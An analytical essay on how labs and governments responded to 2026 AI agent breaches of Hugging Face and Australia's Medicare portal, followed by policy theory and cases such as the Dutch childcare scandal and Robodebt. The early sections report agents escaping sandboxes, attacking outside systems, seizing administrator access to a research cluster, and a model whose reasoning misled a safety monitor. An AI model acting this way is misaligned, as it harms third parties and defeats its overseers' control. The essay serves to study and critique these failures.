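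Anthropic's six-week training delay may matter less than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimate does not cover Anthropic's other measures.

Any such estimate must assume how much progress continues in the meantime. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its rivals have not agreed to wait. A simple calculation, which is not the AI Futures Project's model, shows how small the effect can be. If Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of being the first to reach some dangerous capability, and would make up three-quarters of the lost time, the average delay is 42 days × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 2.6 days. If every leading lab waited six weeks and none could catch up, the delay would be the full 42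 days.

A postponement of two or three days is worth very little by itself, so the case for the delay depends on what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks is long enough to repair a sandbox or test a monitor, and repairs made before training begins protect every later stage.

### A civilisation or a badly sealed sandbox

Four days after OpenAI's full report, a widely read essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was circulating. It described the events as the rise and fall of three secret "AI civilizations", a word that neither of the reports he was summarising used. According to The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), Patel compared one agent to Alexander the Great, called the end of a run a form of death, and wrote that some agents had sacrificed themselves for the swarm.

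The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay dangerously misleading. He argued that agents are software and do not feel, want or die. He said that describing them as if they did draws attention away from OpenAI's lax testing, obscures why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, agreed and quoted Seth's reply at length in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). After the report about the ignored emails, Marcus called for OpenAI's management to be replaced (*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

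Such failures usually stay obscure because a compromised server gives people nothing to picture. Patel's metaphor of a fallen civilisation gave them leaders, loyalty and deaths. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) says the story was compelling because people could understand it. OpenAI had contributed to this framing by describing an "ecosystem" of agents in its own report and quoting their references to a "swarm". An article by the professor Ann Dooms, published by VUB, a university in Brussels, likewise says OpenAI encouraged the human-like framing.

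Seth is right that the logs do not show that agents suffer or sacrifice themselves, but the worry about losing control does not depend on agents having feelings. Platformer bases that worry on the fact that agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI between 13 and 19 July. A more capable set of agents might use such access to keep itself running. Seth also compares agents to water finding its way down a slope, which makes their behaviour sound more predictable than it was. Nobody at OpenAI had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face or foreseen that they would.

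The evidence for a containment failure is strong too. The agents used 14 Hugging Face passwords already exposed on the internet. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been sealed as intended.

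Anthropic's change of mind is the most useful evidence in the dispute. In July it said that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and it repeatedly wrote the same in its reasoning. Researchers then restarted the models from various points in the logs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, behaved much as before when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

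In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. These figures may not apply to real systems, since the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Still, 30 percent is too high for a lab to rely on the model's judgement alone.

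Poor containment let the agents reach other companies, and the models' training helps explain why the agents attacked them. A lab that accepts only one of these explanations will fail to address the other cause.

| Response | If containment was the main problem | If the models' behaviour was the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed sandboxes without live internet | Removes the cause | Limits the damage until a model finds another way out |
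| Monitoring that can halt a run | Catches mistakes in the set-up | Helps, unless the model's reasoning misleads the monitor |
| Training models to stop when a task is impossible | Adds a second layer of protection | Addresses the cause |
| Pausing training | Gives engineers time for repairs | Helps if researchers use the time to study the models |
| Delaying a public release | Does nothing for internal tests | Protects customers, but the model still runs inside the lab |

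Better sandboxes and monitoring were a proportionate response and should have come sooner. They are worth having under either interpretation of the breaches, and they cost little compared with a breach of another company. The monitors still need careful testing. One of Anthropic's would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

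Delaying a release is a poor remedy for what happened at Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was never going to be released. OpenAI's separate evidence of unauthorised behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra is a better reason for that delay.

### What the labs stood to gain

Every company involved had reasons to prefer a particular account of the breach. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which acknowledges a serious failure but also advertises how powerful the models are. Emphasizing the agents' abilities is also less embarrassing than explaining that staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

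In its first report, Anthropic stressed the differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, and pointed out that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that a target was real. When researchers later replayed the episode, the model usually carried on, which suggested that it had stopped by luck. Anthropic published this correction itself, which did some harm to its reputation. Google disclosed its three breaches only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

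Pausing also has commercial consequences, because a lab that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and so has a reason to want them to stop too. In February, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic now supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify. The technology newsletter Stratechery has dismissed Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development as unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI".

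Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for broad access to AI for everyone who defends computer systems. This conclusion suits Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly available models, but the company also had direct experience to support it. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a closed model had refused to help investigate the attack, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model that it could download and run itself. Within days, Nvidia and dozens of other companies had formed an alliance to promote open AI tools for cybersecurity. Critics of open models could cite the same breach, because people who download such models can sometimes remove their safeguards.

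Self-interest does not make these arguments wrong, but it is a good reason to want investigators the labs do not control. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood left gaps. Platformer notes that METR's investigation did not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, the part of the episode most relevant to losing control. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader in that it covers transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

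## How governments turn incidents into investigations and laws

A lab can decide which records an outside evaluator such as METR sees, but it cannot lawfully ignore a subpoena. State prosecutors were using subpoenas within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. Passing a law takes much longer, and many incidents never lead to one. Political scientists' theories about which events lead to laws make a prediction that can be tested against recent AI incidents.

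### Why some events change policy

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Thomas Birkland developed the idea in the 1990s by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition also requires that the event be rare, that it harm a particular place or group, and that the public learn of it at about the same time as officials. Officials therefore have little chance to agree among themselves on what the problem is. Groups that want change present the event as proof of a wider failure, while groups that benefit from existing policy call it a freak accident.

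The 2026 breaches fit this definition loosely, because companies knew about some of them for weeks before the public did. In those cases, the disclosure puts the problem on the agenda, rather than the breach itself.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams of policymaking activity that run largely independently. In the first, events and statistics persuade people that something is a problem. In the second, specialists refine possible solutions until they look workable, affordable and acceptable. The third is politics, meaning the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and who is in office. Attention to a problem is therefore not enough to produce a law. A "policy window" opens when all three streams come together, and it may close within months. People Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs keep a solution ready and wait for a window to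 open.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. Legislators can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to officials, specialists and companies, who usually prefer small adjustments. Pressure builds until an event, or a new way of describing the issue, brings in outsiders. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. American nuclear power was one of their main examples. Officials and industry promoted it with little opposition until critics persuaded other committees, state governments and courts to treat it as a danger.

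Together, the theories predict that an incident will speed up proposals somebody has already drafted, and that the choice among them will depend on how well they fit the story, which may have little to do with how much harm they prevent. Suppose voters care about a voice-cloning fraud for six months. A rule making banks call customers back before large transfers needs three more months of work. A data-centre tax could be ready just as soon but has nothing to do with fraud. The best remedy, a national system for verifying callers, would take two years to design. The call-back rule will probably pass, because it addresses the fraud and can be finished while voters still care.

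Many incidents do not create an opportunity for new policy. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined 63 US federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020. Forty mentioned at least one event connected with traditional concerns such as economic growth or international competition, while only ten mentioned one connected with social or ethical harm. Wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes had all made the news, but they barely appear in the documents. Schiff notes that the incidents may have influenced legislators or the public in ways the documents don't show.

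At a conference before the Hugging Face breach, Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo said that the biggest event does not always drive new regulation. He said that timing, public pressure, media reaction and how shocks combine also matter (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*).

### A fake president and a chatbot that undressed people

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Eighteen days later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law. That law restricts automated calls that use an artificial or recorded voice without the recipient's consent.

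As the theories predict, the FCC could act this quickly because much of the work was already done. It had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, and only days before the Biden call, 26 state attorneys general had urged it to adopt this reading of the law. It also didn't need a vote in Congress.

The ruling addressed the AI voice that had made the Biden call a news story, but the 1991 law already applied to the call because it was a recording. When the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million, it relied on a different law, against falsifying caller ID. Kramer said he had wanted to show the need for regulation, and a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of voter suppression. The ruling still closed a possible gap, because an AI voice that talks with people live is not a recording. The FCC's chairwoman proposed a more ambitious rule only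 after the call. It would have made broadcasters disclose AI in political advertisements, but it had not been adopted when she left office a year later.

The second case, which took longer, involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is available on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. On 2 December, an EU ban began to apply to AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

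The ban's history supports only part of the prediction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, to simplify its rules and postpone some of them. The proposal didn't include the ban, which the European Parliament and national governments added after the Grok scandal. Campaigners had already been calling for bans on "nudification" apps for some time. Perhaps a government needs only a familiar idea and an existing bill to add it to, rather than a finished proposal. A short prohibition is also much quicker to write than the rules for a new regulator.

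The ban was worth having even without a precise count of victims, because it barely restricts legitimate users. But while the amendment banned a harm visible in pictures, it also delayed protection against less visible harms. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. There were practical reasons for a delay, including unfinished technical standards.

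Both cases ended in government action, so they cannot show how often an incident leads to a rule. They also don't show what would have happened without the incidents. The FCC might have issued the same ruling a few months later.

### Whether earlier deepfake policies worked

A quick rule is useful only if it reduces harm. Abraham and colleagues, whose comparison of robotaxi records appeared in April 2026, also used 296 incidents from the AIID to study 22 laws, company policies and declarations that might have reduced harm from deepfakes. They used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate how many incidents to expect each month. They then compared the three months before each measure with the three months after.

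| Measure | Excess incidents before | Excess incidents after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's deepfake detection contest, December 2019 | −1.42 | +0.35 | Yes, a rise |
| TikTok's policy update, August 2020 | +0.05 | −1.73 | Yes, a fall |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | −0.41 | +0.03 | No |
| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | −0.43 | −0.14 | No |

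The figures are in standard deviations, and a negative figure means incidents were low given the amount of attention and the tools available. Abraham and colleagues conclude that early action by a platform worked and later, broader frameworks did not. They say this is because a platform can enforce a policy at a single point, whereas an international declaration cannot reach anonymous users who have copied the software.

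The explanation is plausible, but the TikTok result is very weak evidence for it. In 2020 the database gained only 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month. At 0.25 a month, the chance of recording none in a given three-month period is e^(−0.75), or 47 percent, whatever TikTok does. One news story more or less could have produced most of the fall. The measure also uses the logarithm of the number of incidents, which is undefined at zero, so the result depends on how the researchers adjust for months with no incidents.

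The timing is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues divided the data into five periods, one of which was a 15-month low that they labelled "COVID-era suppression". It began in July 2020, the month before TikTok's update. Platforms also did not always succeed, as no significant change followed a group of labelling policies that began with YouTube's in March 2024.

The comparison also cannot show that the broad frameworks failed. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding. The AI Act's first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025, so their effect could not have appeared in the three months after August 2024. Abraham and colleagues call their results descriptive because other events may have coincided with each measure.

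Their point about control does help in judging the Grok ban. One company runs Grok, so the EU can enforce the ban against it. The ban will do much less to stop someone who has already downloaded an image generator from using it at home.

### What governments did after the Hugging Face breach

The AI agent breaches of 2026 have prompted much more activity than either deepfake case did. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, calls the response a whirlwind and says that "a lot of this may be churn", although some of it could have real force. The table sorts the actions by what they oblige anyone to do. "Talk" includes promises and bills, because neither binds a company.

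| Action | Date in 2026 | Type, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI to preserve its records | 3 August | Inquiry |
| Bill to let the US Department of Homeland Security shut down a model | Reported 4 August | Talk |
| Alabama and California subpoena OpenAI | 20 August and 30 September | Inquiry |
| EU requests information from AI companies | By September | Inquiry |
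| EU AI Act's duties for the most advanced models | Adopted before the breach | Binding rule |
| EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed | Adopted before the breach | Voluntary guidance |
| White House creates the Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Inquiry |
| Australia reviews its response to AI breaches | September to November | Inquiry |
| Australia promises an AI regulator and compulsory reporting | 10 November | Talk |

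The only binding rule in the table is older than the breach. This does not prove that governments underreacted, because OpenAI did not publish its full account until late August, and a law written before then would have been based on guesswork. Asking a company to keep its records takes little effort and has to happen before anyone deletes them. The attorneys general also told OpenAI that it might have broken existing consumer protection and privacy laws, in which case prosecutors may not need a new law.

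The shutdown bill would let Homeland Security slow down or terminate a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not endorse the bill. A reporting requirement fits the facts of the breach better than a shutdown power. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own tests until a week after it ended, so officials would not have known that they needed to switch off the model. A shutdown power might matter in a longer emergency, but it would depend on monitoring and prompt reports. It could also do great damage if officials mistakenly used it on a model that hospitals and businesses rely on.

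President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump had not said what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), so at first it was only talk. On 15 October it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Of these, control is closest to what went wrong at OpenAI.

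### Europe's existing law

Some countries promised new laws, but a European Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place". The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most advanced models, including loss of control, from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has also had the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

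It is unclear whether those powers cover a model still in testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who describes the AI Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. A power to withdraw products would not have helped with the Hugging Face breach, because the model mainly responsible was never on sale.

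The EU also has an enforcement problem. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report a May incident in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The AI Act required that report. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. If Benifei is right, hiring investigators would help more than passing another law. Clarifying how the AI Act applies to tests would still be worthwhile, because a company could otherwise dispute it in court for years.

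### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia offers the clearest example of an AI agent breach influencing legislation. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident completely unacceptable but its direct effects minor.

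Much of the anger was about how long the government had to wait for the news. The delay can be divided into three parts using documents released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not notice the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but does not tell the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
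| The agency knows but the prime minister's office does not | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have found it slightly earlier. It then emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours.

On 10 November Albanese promised a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government rapidly of incidents. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation next year. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from its review, but Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) notes that some only ask it to consider measures such as criminal penalties.

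The breach accelerated existing plans. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) says the government had been toughening its language and preparing AI laws for 2027 before it learned of the breach. But the plans may also have changed. In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. A dedicated regulator goes well beyond that, though the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents abroad may also have influenced the decision.

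Compulsory reporting is a natural response to a company that kept quiet, as OpenAI did, but it would address only part of the delay. Australia already requires firms to disclose some intrusions into their own systems within 72 hours. If the same limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the government would have heard 26 days sooner. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know about the incident, or the last nine, when the message was moving through the government. Shortening those delays would require better monitoring at OpenAI and a government inbox that someone checks at once.

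A reporting duty is still easy to justify. It places little burden on a company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome one. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to the parliamentary committee on AI. The possibility that companies support a rule to avoid a stricter one is no reason to reject it.

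The proposed offence of "failure to prevent" harm is harder to judge. It would make a company criminally liable if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Its effect would depend on what counts as reasonable. A clear standard, such as cutting dangerous tests off from the internet, would give labs a strong incentive to comply. A vague one could lead a lab to search its old records less thoroughly, for fear of finding evidence against itself. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its old records.

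### Warning shots and treaties

AI safety advocates call an event a "warning shot" if it is serious enough to reveal a future danger but is not itself a global catastrophe. Many hope that a warning shot would bring governments together. Past disasters and discoveries have had very different results.

| Event | What was already in place | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | A UN-affiliated nuclear agency, but no harm outside the United States | Voluntary safety reviews |
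| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | UN negotiations, and substitutes for the chemicals in development | A binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | The same nuclear agency, with the Soviet Union as a member | Two binding treaties within five months |
| Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 | The agency and the treaties that followed Chernobyl | A non-binding action plan |
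| Covid-19 pandemic, from 2020 | The World Health Organization and its regulations | A treaty adopted in 2025, without the United States |

Governments agreed fastest when a trusted organisation already existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, a remedy was available and their interests were compatible. Chernobyl's fallout reached Scandinavia, and physicists could trace it to one reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency had lawyers and engineers whom both Cold War sides would work with. Covid-19 did far more damage, but governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines.

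These events are few and famous, and the helpful conditions are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. Fukushima only partly fits the pattern, because it had a clear cause and an experienced agency but produced no treaty. Perhaps governments felt less need for one because the 1986 treaties already existed, much as the European Commission sees no need for another AI law.

The 2026 breaches meet some of the conditions. The cause is known from OpenAI's logs, and the Medicare breach crossed a border. But no international AI body has the nuclear agency's combination of expertise and standing, the direct harm was small, and Australia and the United States were already quarrelling over how to regulate technology companies. These breaches alone are therefore unlikely to lead to a treaty. They may have a slower effect, as Three Mile Island did. After that accident, American nuclear companies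 founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl that institute became the model for a worldwide association.

### Preparing for the next crisis

Some advocates conclude that they should draft laws now and wait for an incident that makes people want them, because legislators rarely act on dangers nobody has felt. London's smog of 1952, for example, led to a clean air law. No terrorist has yet attacked with a virus made from mail-order DNA, and the United States still does not require companies that make DNA to order to check whether a customer is ordering a dangerous virus, although the proposal has wide support and the industry has called for it.

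A crisis can lead legislators to pass a law that does not fit the problem. In 1961 Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a bill aimed largely at high drug prices, and it made little progress. The following summer, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress passed the bill that October without its main measures on prices. The new law strengthened safety rules and also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. But thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the Food and Drug Administration had already kept it off the American market under the old law. The effectiveness requirement has kept useless drugs from patients but has also delayed useful ones, and economists still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

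Waiting for a full investigation improves the fit but risks missing the window. The expected value of a law is

chance of passing × (chance of fitting × benefit − chance of not fitting × harm)

Suppose a law would bring $100 million in benefits if it fits the problem. The table compares three approaches using invented probabilities.

| Approach | Chance of passing | Chance of fitting | Value if a bad fit does $40 million of harm | Value if it does $100 million |
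|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a law in the weeks after an incident | 80% | 50% | $24 million | $0 |
| Wait for a full investigation | 20% | 90% | $17 million | $16 million |
| Have a draft ready and adjust it | 80% | 70% | $46 million | $32 million |

On these figures, preparation is the best approach in both columns. This result depends on the prepared draft having a 70 percent chance of fitting. The chance could be lower, because people who draft laws in advance may plan for the disaster they fear most instead of the one that happens. If it falls below 60 percent, waiting becomes better in the right-hand column.

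This is a good reason to prepare measures that would help after many different incidents, such as a duty to keep logs, a power to obtain them and money for investigators. It is a weaker reason to prepare something as specific as a shutdown power. An expiry date would limit the damage from a law passed in haste.

Some advocates recommend publicising whichever incidents best support the policy they already want. This may well work, since availability entrepreneurs succeed this way. But if every group does it, legislators will see only the incidents that help some group's case and will have even less idea which harms are common.

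## Why large harms without a vivid incident draw little response

Some of the worst harm from automated decisions has come through thousands of letters to separate households, each of which saw only its own, so campaigners had no single incident to publicise. The Dutch and Australian governments both sent such letters for years. Officials, lawyers and recipients gave early warnings, so ignorance does not explain why the governments kept sending them.

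### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch tax administration has paid parents an allowance towards childcare. If it found an error, such as a missing signature, it reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. The law did not require this "all or nothing" approach. The poorest parents generally received the largest allowances, so they faced the largest demands.

A vivid incident made enforcement harsher. In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The fraud had nothing to do with childcare, but according to the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), it gave new force to an existing campaign against benefit fraud. The tax administration received €25 million for extra checks and had to earn that amount back each year by reducing incorrect payments. It used a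 self-learning model, built from examples of correct and incorrect claims, to choose which applications to check. One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority later found the process discriminatory.

The model was only part of the problem, and a more accurate one would have left other harmful practices in place. When officials suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, they stopped payments to all the parents who used it, and assumed without any figures that 80 percent of them were in the wrong. They also refused affordable repayment plans to anyone they considered malicious or grossly negligent. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received that label from 2012 to 2019, and a random check found it unjustified, by later criteria, in 94 percent of cases.

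Estimates of the number of people harmed have grown. Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021) put the number at around 10,000 families, who had to repay tens of thousands of euros. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) refers to tens of thousands of parents. It also reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though the debts may not have caused every removal.

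| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The government's lawyer describes a proportionate alternative | The tax administration chooses the strict approach |
| Late 2012 | Officials advise against reclaiming every year's payments in one case | The highest administrative court upholds full recovery, and the junior finance minister accepts it |
| Late 2014 | Tax officials propose reclaiming only the contribution a parent failed to pay | Officials at the social affairs ministry oppose changing the law |
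| March 2017 | A tax official recommends compensating one group of parents | Managers reject the advice, and the minister does not hear of it |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman recommends compensating the same group | The next minister treats the case as isolated |

Two former ministers complained that a "layer of loam" kept information from reaching them, an example of how risk signals get dampened. The complaint is only partly fair, because Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, received letters from affected parents in 2013 and 2014 and had earlier read a memo about the large repayments without asking further questions.

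Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few persistent members of parliament finally forced the government to act. In June 2019 the junior finance minister, Menno Snel, learned that the tax administration had wrongly treated one group of parents as potential fraudsters. The court reversed its position that October, and the all-or-nothing approach ended in December. The whole government resigned in January 2021.

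The government may then have overreacted. It promised victims at least €30,000 each, and 44,000 people received compensation. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises a newspaper investigation that found at least 20,000 of them were not victims. If so, the government misspent at least €600 million. The finance ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file.

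It was reasonable to accept some wrong payments to avoid accusing innocent parents again. But officials had warned from the start that the tax administration's records could show which parents had received a letter and a chance to respond, and politicians blocked the use of those records. The mistake also delayed support for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

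### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple automation rather than machine learning. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging her annual income assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government sends her a debt notice, and she has to find old payslips to prove it wrong.

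The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* gives a higher figure, A$1.73 billion raised against more than 400,000 people, because it counts all the unlawful debts, including unpaid ones.

The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later heard that officials had ignored legal advice. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses ministers of dismissing concerns for almost five years. That statement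 came from a rival party, but the commission itself, according to the Goulburn Post, rejected as untrue former prime minister Scott Morrison's evidence that he had been told income averaging was established practice.

Two women with legal aid lawyers challenged the scheme in court. The government cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt before a judge could rule on it. In November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Days later it conceded Deanna Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared her debt unlawful. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced the remaining debts to zero.

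Cancelling Masterton's debt was fair to her, but it kept the general question out of court for several months. An institution that settles each complaint separately can go on making the same mistake, because no single case becomes large enough to test the system.

### One person and a statistic

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will give generously to save one sick girl but resist a small tax that would prevent many deaths. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, participants could donate up to $5 to fight hunger in Africa.

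| What participants read about | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali | $2.38 |
| Statistics about millions of hungry people | $1.14 |
| Rokia and the statistics together | $1.43 |

Later evidence for this effect is much weaker. A 2016 review of 41 results by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maximilian Maier and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Their participants made hypothetical donations, which may have affected the result. Even so, the original finding is a poor basis for predicting how a government will behave.

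Britain's Post Office scandal is more suggestive. Prosecutors used evidence from faulty accounting software to help convict hundreds of people who ran local branches. The High Court found in 2019 that the software was unreliable, but most of the convictions stood until 2024. That January, millions watched a television drama about a few of the victims, and within a week the prime minister promised a law to overturn the convictions. Years of campaigning and a public inquiry also contributed.

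In the Dutch and Australian cases, individual stories often failed to prompt a response. Newspapers reported a suicide linked to Robodebt in 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years. When a woman criticised the scheme in print, also in 2017, the government gave a journalist details of her benefits history to dispute her account. Individual stories can also make officials care about a problem while leading them to think it is rare. The Dutch House of Representatives found that ministers heard mostly about particular cases and so did not realise how many parents were affected.

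### Harm spread over people with little power

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a large group is hard to organise when each member has little to gain. Robodebt took an average of about A$2,000 from each person who paid. Anyone who spent A$5,000 on a lawyer to recover that amount would have lost money even if they won. The total was very large, but a legal challenge was worthwhile only through a class action or with a publicly funded lawyer.

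Olson's argument explains the Dutch case less well, because many parents lost tens of thousands of euros and had strong reason to fight but lacked the means. Parents deemed grossly negligent often had the lowest incomes and largest debts, and for years the courts sided with the tax administration.

Arkansas had a similar problem with the software that cut Tammy Dobbs's home care. According to Hoffmann, it miscalculated the care hours of more than 19 percent of the people in the programme. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit made them inspect the software.

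However, institutions do not always neglect harms to people with little power. In 2023, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of them were circulating. One of them, then 14, began lobbying politicians with her mother, and members of Congress from both parties soon reintroduced a bill on such images. The girls had little formal power, but the harm to them was easier to understand than an error in a benefits calculation.

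### Getting used to warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept repeated anomalies because nothing has yet gone wrong. Her example was the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had found unexpected damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after several earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven people died.

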